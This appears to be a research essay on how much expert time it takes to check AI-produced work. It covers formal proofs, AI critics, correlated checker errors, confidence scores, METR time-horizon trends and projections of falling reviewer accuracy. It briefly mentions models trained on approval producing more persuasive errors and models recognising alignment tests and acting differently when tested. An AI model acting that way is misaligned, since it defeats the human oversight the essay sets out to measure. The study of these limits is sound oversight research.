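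OpenAI's mathematical work in 2026 shows how much expert time formal proof can save and what work it leaves to experts. In February the company published a model's attempts at ten research-level problems. Their correctness was hard to establish without expert review, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). Later in the year it announced ten new results, this time with Lean proofs that the model had written. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* puts the cost of finding the solutions at about $2,000. On 6 October the company released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. They came from a trial on roughly 4,000 problems, and most took about three hours of computing each, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

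OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts less than 24 hours after releasing them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The cause was a sign error that invalidated an argument in one paper and affected two others. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* adds that the company revised 14 more. Accounts differ on who found the sign error. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts, while Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's statement that it found the problems in an internal audit.

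The 17 withdrawn or revised manuscripts are 2.4% of the total, but this counts only the errors found so far, and most of the work has had little review. Infobae reported in late November that about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but also expects some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is mainly concerned about the results without a Lean proof. If each group has one main result, there are about 216 of these. If each took an expert one week to check, which is only a guess, one person would need about four years to check them all.

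A Lean proof also doesn't guarantee that the accompanying paper is right. In September OpenAI published a paper and a Lean proof for the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid motion. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge then found that the two don't match. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. The theorem is therefore probably true, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn the method are reading an argument the Lean code doesn't verify.

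According to Mint, the model took about 88 hours to find the Navier–Stokes solution and another 17 hours to formalise and verify it. If AI systems can do this reliably, formal proof will take little expert time even for very difficult results. But experts still want to examine important results themselves. OpenAI published a Lean proof with its claimed disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how fast computers can solve certain problems. Inc. Russia reports that three complexity theorists, two of whom helped formulate the hypothesis, will still check it.

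A proof checker can't show whether a result is important or clearly explained, and a correct theorem can be of little use if nobody understands why it is true. One mathematician told Infobae's sources that he would probably have deleted some of the manuscripts if a stranger had emailed them. Another described a colleague who couldn't follow the paper on one of his favourite problems.

### Critics and debate

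Most professional work has no formal statement to prove, so people have tried using AI critics, which list possible faults in the work for a person to confirm. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI found that AI critics caught more bugs in code than contractors paid to review it, but also reported bugs that didn't exist. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and made fewer false reports.

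In a debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge picks the winner. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan and colleagues (2024) asked people questions about stories they had not read. The participants were right 88% of the time after a debate and 60% without one. The models in the experiment are now long out of date.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, May 2026) tested critics on much harder material. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and others from three AI systems with access to the manuscript, its data files and its code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and supported by the evidence.

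| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Criticisms that were correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

About one in six AI criticisms was wrong, so an expert has to check each one. The AI systems made more mistakes than the best human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. About a quarter of the AI criticisms appeared in no human review, and 82% of these were correct. The AI systems typically erred because they lacked knowledge of a subfield's conventions, lost track of long supplementary files, or treated minor issues as major.

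The study measured whether the reviewers' criticisms were correct. It could not measure what share of a paper's errors they found, because nobody knew how many errors the papers contained. The judgments of correctness are also uncertain because they are expert opinions. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its correctness 86% of the time, but they would often have agreed by chance because most criticisms were rated correct. Kim and colleagues describe the agreement as only fair after a standard correction for chance, although another measure that is better suited to such lopsided data gives a high value.

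The scientists spent 469 hours in total, or about seven minutes per rating, including the time to read the papers. At that pace, checking a critic's output can take up much of the time the critic is supposed to save. If an expert has an hour to review a document containing one error, with a κ of 60 minutes, reading alone gives a 63% chance of catching it. If the expert also has a critic that finds 60% of errors and lists four possible faults per document, checking the list takes 28 minutes. Spending the other 32 minutes reading raises the chance to 77%. If the expert stops after checking the list, the chance is 60%, slightly lower than with no critic, but the review takes about half as long.

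The calculation assumes that the expert recognises every real error the critic lists, and that the errors the critic misses are no harder for the expert to find than the ones it lists. In practice, a critic may help the expert find errors faster without making the expert's final judgment more accurate, as the new interface did in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*.

### When AI checkers make the same mistakes

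Having several AI systems check the same work can cheaply reduce the human share further. If two checkers each miss 30% of the errors and their misses are unrelated, only 9% of the errors get past both. If they always miss the same errors, 30% still get through. When checkers tend to miss the same errors, their misses are called correlated.

AI reviewers resemble each other more than human reviewers do. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers and counted how often both criticisms made the same point about the same part. This happened in 21% of pairs from two AI systems and about 3% of pairs from two people. A single AI reviewer raised 27% of the points that human reviewers had made, and the three AI systems together raised 46%. They would have raised about 61% if they had been independent and every point had been equally easy to think of. Some points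 are harder to think of than others, so some of this shortfall would occur even with independent reviewers.

In *VeriHarness*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 ten times on each of a set of tasks from banking, law and consulting. When all ten runs gave the same answer to a question, that answer was wrong 34% of the time. An expert who checked only the points where the runs disagreed would miss all of these errors. Zhang and colleagues also cite Goel and colleagues (2025), who found that a model's errors correlate with those of a judge from the same model family.

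VeriHarness is meant to avoid this problem by making the checker look for evidence outside the model. It is an *agentic verifier*, an AI system that opens source files, recalculates totals and runs code instead of only reading the draft. One part investigates the points on which the ten runs disagree, and another looks for evidence against the points on which they agree. In one example, all the runs labelled a revenue figure as dollars, but the source's metadata showed that it was in euros.

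On five benchmarks of long office and coding tasks, this raised the average score from 47.2 to 53.4 with Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 49.6 to 56.1 with Claude Opus 4.8. Choosing the most common answer raised it by less than a point. Part of the gain came from choosing the best of the ten runs, almost entirely on tasks where the runs disagreed. On the banking, law and consulting tasks, this part was 6.1 points when the runs disagreed and only 0.6 when they all gave the same answer. In about 70% of the shared errors it failed to correct, the verifier had checked a correct intermediate result, and the mistake came in a later step.

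The study had no human reviewers, so it doesn't show how much expert time an agentic verifier saves. The verifier does record the check, evidence and verdict for each claim it examined, and it lists what it could not settle. This should lower κ for an expert who repeats the checks. The expert still has to look for mistakes in what every run accepted, which are the hardest to see in the record.

### Citations and stated confidence

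If an AI system gives a confidence level with each answer, an expert can check only the doubtful ones. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) measured how much checking this saves on six kinds of document work from financial services, such as extracting the terms of a fund or screening names against a list. Four AI models did the work in three ways, and Ahuja calculated the share of answers a reviewer would have to check so that no more than 1% of all answers remained wrong. Ahuja set a confidence threshold on half of the cases and tested it on the other half.

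| What the AI system had to do | Answers needing review | Configurations that stayed within 1% error | Average running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task | 100% | 20 of 20 | 10 s |
| Also cite sources and state its confidence | 49% | 17 of 20 | 12 s |
| Also check its own answers | 44% | 16 of 20 | 22 s |

Ahuja presents the version with the self-check as the one that breaks the error limit, but the version without it also broke the limit in three configurations, a difference of only one. The self-check reduced the review by another five percentage points, but it nearly doubled the running time and did not improve accuracy.

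The 100% figure for the plain version follows from Ahuja's rule that a reviewer can't skip anything without a stated confidence. In practice, a firm could learn from a pilot which kinds of work are safe. Every model extracted fund terms perfectly in every configuration, so the firm could skip most of that review without any confidence scores. The scores were only moderately informative. They averaged 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 means they separate right from wrong answers no better than chance and 1 means they do so perfectly. For summaries of real documents, the average was 0.52.

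The study had no human reviewers, so its error limit assumes that reviewers would correct every mistake in the answers they check. Low-confidence answers are probably harder to check than the rest, in which case skipping half of the answers saves less than half of the checking time.

Citations mainly save time on each answer the expert does check. In an earlier example, placing the source beside each of a report's 60 claims cut the full check from five hours to one. If the expert could also skip 51% of the claims, the check would take about half an hour. But a quoted passage can be genuine without supporting the claim. Ahuja found that 93% of citations quoted text that was in the document, but tested only that. An expert still has to judge whether the passage supports the claim and whether the answer leaves out something important.

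### Whether the tools change how checking cost grows

None of these studies timed reviewers on tasks of different lengths, so none directly measures how the tools affect the checking exponent b. The way the tools work suggests that critics, citations and stated confidence mostly reduce checking time without changing how fast it grows with task length, while tests and formal proofs can also slow that growth. The table gives the hours of expert time in an illustrative case where a full check without tools takes a quarter of the task length.

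| Tool | 4-hour task | 40-hour task | 400-hour task | Exponent between the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Stated confidence halves the review | 0.5 | 5 | 50 | 1 |
| Existing tests replace 90% of the check, and the results take an hour to read | 1.1 | 2 | 11 | 0.74 |
| The same, but an expert first writes the tests, in 10% of the task length | 1.5 | 6 | 51 | 0.93 |
| A formal proof leaves only a statement that takes an hour to check | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

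Stated confidence may save even less checking time on long work than the table suggests. If the expert accepts a 1% error rate, a report with 60 independent claims has a 45% chance of containing at least one error, and a report with 600 almost certainly does. To keep a long report as reliable as a short one, the expert has to set a stricter limit and skip fewer claims. A critic's list of possible errors also tends to grow with the length of the work, and the expert still has to search the whole work for errors the critic missed.

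Existing tests slow the growth of checking cost only until the parts they don't cover take up most of the review, as in the earlier example of a job checked partly by tests. If an expert has to write the tests first, the exponent gets close to 1 much sooner. AI systems can write the tests, but then an expert has to check them.

Formal proof can bring the exponent close to 0, because a proof of a thousand pages may establish a theorem that takes one page to state. This requires someone to specify in advance exactly what the work must achieve, which is possible for a theorem and some properties of a program, but rarely for a business plan or a research programme. For these, the available tools reduce the hours of checking without changing how fast those hours grow.

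## Projecting when expert accuracy falls

If errors in longer work take longer to find, reviewers who keep spending the same time on each item will catch fewer of them as AI systems take on longer tasks. How soon this matters depends on how fast the tasks are getting longer, how much harder longer work is to check, and whether reviewers will get more time. Only the growth in task length has a long record of measurements, in the form of time horizons.

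### How fast time horizons are growing

To measure a time horizon, METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. An AI agent then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the agent's success rate, which falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tracks the results for new models.

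*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a horizon of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, from March 2023, and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. The horizon therefore doubled 7.5 times in 35 months, or once every 4.7 months.

Estimates of the doubling time depend on which models they include. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (METR, 2025) found that task length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. With a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) found a doubling every 131 days (about four months) for models since 2023 and every 89 days (about three months) for models since 2024. Over a year, task length would grow 3.3-fold with a doubling time of seven months, 8-fold with four months, and 16-fold with three.

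The highest horizon estimates are the least certain. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, had a horizon of at least 16 hours, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the tasks it used. To locate the point where a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and few of its tasks were hard enough. The estimate for Opus 4.6 already had this problem, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the two ends of that interval are 15 months of progress apart. Lee quotes METR's David Rein describing the measurement as "extremely noisy."

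METR's time horizon trend is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons moved by a factor of 2.3 in either direction when the error in the human times was as large as the typical difference between people.

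However, the doubling time also depends on the choice of tasks. When METR increased its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimate for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made progress across the same models look faster. METR reports that only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more, and that most of the longer tasks have estimated rather than measured human times.

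Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same difficulty for an AI system either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data on 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for the systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, but difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The best models passed through the easy range in 2023 and 2024, so a trend that includes those years may overstate how fast horizons will grow.

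In November 2026, METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that require judgement. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, although the best had improved in a year from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar". METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

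Time horizons are limited evidence about expert review. METR's original tasks have success criteria that a computer can evaluate, so nobody has to read the output to grade it. Expert review matters most for work without such criteria, where the growth of time horizons is much less certain.

### Horizons and the work people delegate

A 16-hour time horizon refers to how long the task would take a person, not how long an AI system works alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

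It also doesn't mean that people can delegate 16-hour tasks, since the system is expected to fail half of them. Thomas Kwa, a main author of METR's original paper, makes this point in a note for METR. Some tasks are worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, particularly when mistakes have serious consequences and the results are hard to verify. METR can't say how long those tasks may be. To measure a 99% horizon, it would need about 300 varied tasks in each band of task length, almost none of them faulty.

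Success rates also differ between tasks in ways the average doesn't show. When METR tested GPT-5 on tasks close to its horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and sometimes succeeded on the rest. A firm that learns which tasks its system can do reliably could delegate those and keep the others for people.

METR treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. A reviewer of such a batch has less time for each problem, but no single solution is harder to check. A single 1,000-hour project can increase κ itself, because its parts have to fit together.

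Data from OpenAI show how much the growth rate depends on the success rate people require. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents completed its own research tasks without help. The last two rows below come from fitting a curve like METR's to each month's two success rates, with the middle of each band as the task length, and are not OpenAI's figures.

| OpenAI's research tasks | March 2026 | October 2026 |
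|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Calculated 50% time horizon | 51 min | 133 min |
| Calculated 80% time horizon | 13 min | 16 min |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to METR's trend, but the 80% horizon doubles only about every 19 months. This calculation is rough because each curve is drawn from only two figures, with no others to check it against, and because the 80% horizons are far shorter than any task in the data. The mix of tasks may also have changed, and it strongly affects the success rate. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code for running and serving models.

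Naam reaches a similar conclusion from more detailed data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He puts the 80% horizon on real work at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the METR trend predicts. The exact match with the table is partly luck, because he raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or unsolvable requests and for faults in the agents' tools.

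Some of the difference between benchmark and workplace horizons comes from how METR times people. Its testers start each task without background knowledge, so they are slower than an employee who knows the project. A task that METR counts as two hours might take that employee much less. This would make workplace horizons shorter at every date, but wouldn't by itself slow their growth.

A projection of review accuracy depends on how fast the tasks that people delegate and then have to check grow in length. If firms delegate tasks that AI completes successfully half the time and rely on review to catch the failures, task length may double about every four months, as in METR's estimate. If they delegate only tasks that usually succeed, it may grow much more slowly.

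### How long a fall would take

The projection below is an illustration. It combines METR's doubling times with the exponential detection curve and assumed values for everything else.

A reviewer who catches 90% of errors spends 2.3κ on each item, where κ is the mean time to find an error. If κ grows 3.3-fold (1.7 doublings) and the review time stays the same, that time equals only 0.69κ, and the reviewer catches 50% of errors.

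Suppose that κ grows with task length H in proportion to Hᵇ, where b is the checking exponent. If task length doubles every d months, κ doubles every d/b months, and the fall from 90% to 50% takes

1.73 × d/b

months. With a doubling time of four months, this gives about 7 months if κ grows in proportion to task length (b = 1) and about 14 if it grows with the square root (b = 0.5). A team that caught 90% of errors at the start of January 2027 would therefore catch 50% by the end of July 2027 in the first case and by the end of February 2028 in the second.

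Review time may also change. If the time for each item doubles every v months, the fall takes

1.73 / (b/d − 1/v)

months. If 1/v is at least as large as b/d, review time keeps up with κ and accuracy doesn't fall. If review time halves every v months instead, the minus sign becomes a plus.

| Review time per item | Checking exponent (b) | Months from 90% to 50%, task length doubling every 3 months | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
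|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 5 | 7 | 12 |
| Fixed | 0.5 | 10 | 14 | 24 |
| Doubles every year | 1 | 7 | 10 | 29 |
| Doubles every year | 0.5 | 21 | 42 | No fall |
| Halves every year | 1 | 4 | 5 | 8 |
| Halves every year | 0 | 21 | 21 | 21 |

Adding review time helps much more when the checking exponent, b, is low. If task length doubles every four months, doubling review time every year delays the fall in accuracy by only three months when b is 1, but by more than two years when b is 0.5. However, a review that takes half an hour now would take four hours in three years under this policy.

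In the last row, the work never becomes harder to check, and accuracy falls only because experts have less time for each item. Something like this may already be happening at the software company that He and colleagues studied, where the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled in a little over a year. In that case, the human cost ratio would not predict the decline in accuracy.

The table's figures would be very different if delegated work followed the 80% horizon calculated from OpenAI's data. That horizon doubles every 19 months, so with a fixed review time and b = 1, expert accuracy would take almost three years to fall from 90% to 50%.

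### Why the start is hard to predict

All of these periods begin when reviewers catch 90% of errors, and the start date is harder to estimate than how long the fall lasts. The next table follows a reviewer who starts with eight times as much time as a 90% catch rate requires. Task length doubles every four months, b is 1, and the reviewer's time per item stays constant.

| Month | Actual review time divided by the time needed to catch 90% | Share of errors caught |
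|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | Over 99.99% |
| 4 | 4 | 99.99% |
| 8 | 2 | 99% |
| 12 | 1 | 90% |
| 16 | 0.5 | 68% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 44% |
| 24 | 0.125 | 25% |

The share of errors caught falls by 10 percentage points in the first year and by another 65 in the second. Someone who looked only at the first eight months would have little reason to worry about the review process.

The same fall would have come four months later if the reviewer had started with sixteen times the necessary time, and eight months earlier if the reviewer had started with only twice the necessary time. So the speed of the fall depends on how fast κ grows, but its starting date depends on how much spare review time people have today. Finding that out requires measuring κ for the work in question, and hardly any such measurements exist for long pieces of AI work. At b = 1, misjudging today's task length by ErnestScribbler's factor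 of 2.3 would also move the date by about five months in either direction.

The fall would be more gradual if some errors are much easier to find than others. Suppose that half of all errors have a κ 25 times as long as the other half, as in the earlier example with 2 and 50 minutes. The overall catch rate then takes 4.1 doublings of κ to fall from 90% to 50% instead of 1.7, or 16 months instead of 7. Over those 16 months, the share of hard errors caught falls from 80% to 9%, while the reviewer still catches most of the easy ones. If the hard errors are also the serious ones, the overall rate understates how much worse the review has become.

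### Other reasons why accuracy might fall

Expert accuracy could fall on one of these schedules for reasons other than the rising cost of checking. AI systems are becoming more skilled relative to the people who judge them, training may make their output more persuasive, and they are taking on work whose results take longer to appear. Each could reduce accuracy even if the human cost ratio stayed the same.

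A gap in skill limits which errors a reviewer can recognise, however much time they have. Giving reviewers more time can show whether they lack skill or just time. If reviewers who catch half of the errors in an hour lack only time, the exponential curve predicts that they will catch 94% in four hours. They will still catch about half if they lack the knowledge to recognise the rest. A result near 50% would favour the skill gap as a predictor, especially if experts with more specialised knowledge did better in the original hour.

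The two predictors also lead to different expectations for work that people still do better than AI. METR's staff, for example, rejected every evaluation that AI models designed for them. If accuracy depends on relative skill, the staff's verdicts should stay reliable as long as they design evaluations better than the models do, even if assessing an evaluation takes as long as writing one. If accuracy depends on how long checking takes relative to writing, reviewers should already be making mistakes on such slow checks whenever they are short of time.

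Training that rewards persuasive output can make errors harder to find without making tasks any longer. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, the estimated κ rose from 7.4 to 12.6 minutes after training, on the same kind of problem. In the projection with b = 1 and a four-month doubling time, task growth would take three months to have the same effect. To compare the two causes, researchers could train one copy of a model on people's approval and another on correctness, then have experts review both copies' work on short and long tasks. If the experts missed many more errors from the copy trained on approval, and task length made little difference, the training method would be the better predictor. In a company's records, the effect of training would appear as a sudden drop in expert accuracy when a new model arrived, including on tasks no longer than before.

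The over-trust in Lijo's model can last longer when outcomes arrive late, a delay that Catalini and colleagues count in their cost of verification. Reviewers who check too little won't realize it until the errors they missed start to cause trouble. That may take a week for a wrong figure in an invoice and decades for a flawed pension forecast.

An experiment could separate the effect of late outcomes from that of verification cost by shortening the delay. A firm could audit the work its reviewers approve and tell a randomly chosen half of them within days what they missed. If these reviewers became more accurate and the others, doing the same tasks, did not, the delay would be a better predictor than the cost ratio. The firm should also log review times, because the feedback might work by making people check for longer. If it did, that would support the idea that accuracy depends on actual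 and required review time, but it would still be evidence against using the cost ratio as the warning sign.

The best evidence for the cost ratio would be that accuracy falls as tasks get longer when review time is fixed, and recovers when review time grows as much as κ does. The AI system, the experts and the kind of work would have to stay the same. A skill gap could also make accuracy fall on longer tasks, but it could not explain the recovery.

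### A programme to test the prediction

An organisation that reviews a lot of AI work could test the prediction with the work it already has. It would sort items by how long they would take a person to do, for example about 1, 4, 16 and 64 hours, then plant known errors in some of them before review and record what share the reviewers caught. Comparing work of different lengths from the same AI system avoids waiting for longer tasks to arrive and keeps changes in the system from distorting the results.

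The number of planted errors an organisation needs depends on how small a decline it wants to detect. If the share of errors caught falls from 90% to 50%, it needs about 20 planted errors in each group to have an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. To detect the decline earlier, when the share has fallen only to 80%, it needs about 200 in each group.

With logged review times, κ can be estimated from the share of errors caught. Suppose reviewers spend 20 minutes on each item and catch 80% of the planted errors in four-hour tasks but 55% in eight-hour tasks. On the exponential curve, κ is about 12 minutes for the shorter tasks and 25 for the longer ones. κ roughly doubles when task length doubles, so b is about 1. The log should also record which sources and tests the reviewer opened, because reviewers won't catch more errors by spending longer on the wrong kind of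 check.

Giving some reviewers less time than usual could provide a much earlier warning that accuracy will fall. In the month-by-month example, reviewers still catch 99% of errors in month 8, but with a quarter of their normal time they would catch 68%, a level that ordinary review doesn't fall to until month 16. The test works because cutting the time to a quarter has the same effect on the curve as doubling κ twice. It should use copies of work that somebody else reviews properly, so that the hurried verdicts do no harm.

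Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than the ones AI systems make. Reusing real errors from earlier audits would help make them realistic. Realism is particularly important if AI tools do some of the reviewing. Girit, Hariharan and Shor report in METR's *Notes* that recent models are increasingly able to recognise tests of alignment, often because the environment looks fake. A reviewing model might similarly recognise an artificial error and then check more carefully than it does in normal work.

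A second expert should review a random sample of items, with no time limit and without knowing the first verdict, to find errors that nobody planted. If the first reviewer found 30 natural errors in the sample and the second finds 10 more, the first caught at most 75% of the total, and less if both missed some. Lijo recommends this kind of blind audit for work done with and without AI, after the worker has handed it over. A defect is anything the task's owner would send back. Auditing both kinds of work would show whether AI had made the finished work worse or whether people's own work had always had as many errors.

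Splitting the results by task length keeps a change in the mix of work from being mistaken for a change in reviewers' accuracy. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of errors in one-hour tasks and 50% in eight-hour tasks. If the long tasks' share of all errors rises from 10% to 40%, the overall catch rate falls from 86% to 74%, even though the reviewers are as accurate as before at each length. Conversely, if a firm adds many short, easy tasks, its average may improve while its experts get worse at judging the long ones. Each comparison should also stay within one kind of work, because success varies so much between kinds of research at OpenAI.

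### How many clean audits are enough

An organisation may also want to show that few errors remain in the work it has approved. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below q, it needs to audit about 3/q randomly chosen items and find no errors. The same rule gave 352 drafts in Lijo's example. If a fraction q of approved items contain an error, the chance that n randomly chosen items are all error-free is (1 − q)ⁿ. This drops to 5% when n is about 3/q, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3.

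| Error rate to rule out (q) | Clean audits needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

These numbers assume that every audit is clean and that the auditor misses nothing. If one audit finds an error, the organisation needs about 4.7/q audits in total, or 474 for an error rate of 1%. An auditor who detects only 80% of flawed items would need about 375 clean audits to rule out an error rate of 1%.

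The rule makes long tasks extremely slow to certify, because each band of task length needs its own audits. At GDPval's ratio of review time to production time, a careful check of a four-hour task takes a little over an hour, so 300 checks take one person about two months. For 400-hour tasks, each check takes 108 hours, and 300 checks take one person about 16 working years. If AI companies replace their models every few months, an organisation would need a large team to finish auditing a model before it was out of date. The organisation could settle for ruling out an error rate of 10% on its longest tasks, which would take one expert about a year and a half.

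### What is already public

The best public data describe what AI systems can do. METR publishes its time horizons with the underlying data and analysis code, so outsiders such as Fithian can recalculate them. OpenAI has released success rates by task length for most of 2026, and Google has released similar figures for a single period, according to Naam. These series can help estimate how fast delegated tasks are growing, but they don't measure whether a person would have noticed the failures.

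There is much less public data on human review. Some experiments use planted errors, such as the code reviews by Baum and colleagues, but they cover short work and aren't repeated as AI systems improve. Neither GDPval nor the company records that He and colleagues analysed include review times by task length. No AI company appears to regularly publish planted-error results, untimed second reviews or review times by task length.

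Companies may also be reluctant to release such records. Newsroom America reports that a METR study of AI-assisted research at Anthropic came out in November 2026 with heavy redactions, and Naam complains that the redactions removed the most compelling evidence. Review times and catch rates would reveal less about a company's research than its internal results do, but they could embarrass the company if they showed that approval means little.

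METR could supply a small part of the missing evidence without new experiments by publishing the review times and estimated writing times that maintainers recorded in its March 2026 study of AI-written patches. Plotting review time against estimated writing time would give a first estimate of how review time grows with task length. However, it would cover only short patches and would show how long people spent reviewing rather than how long a sound check required.
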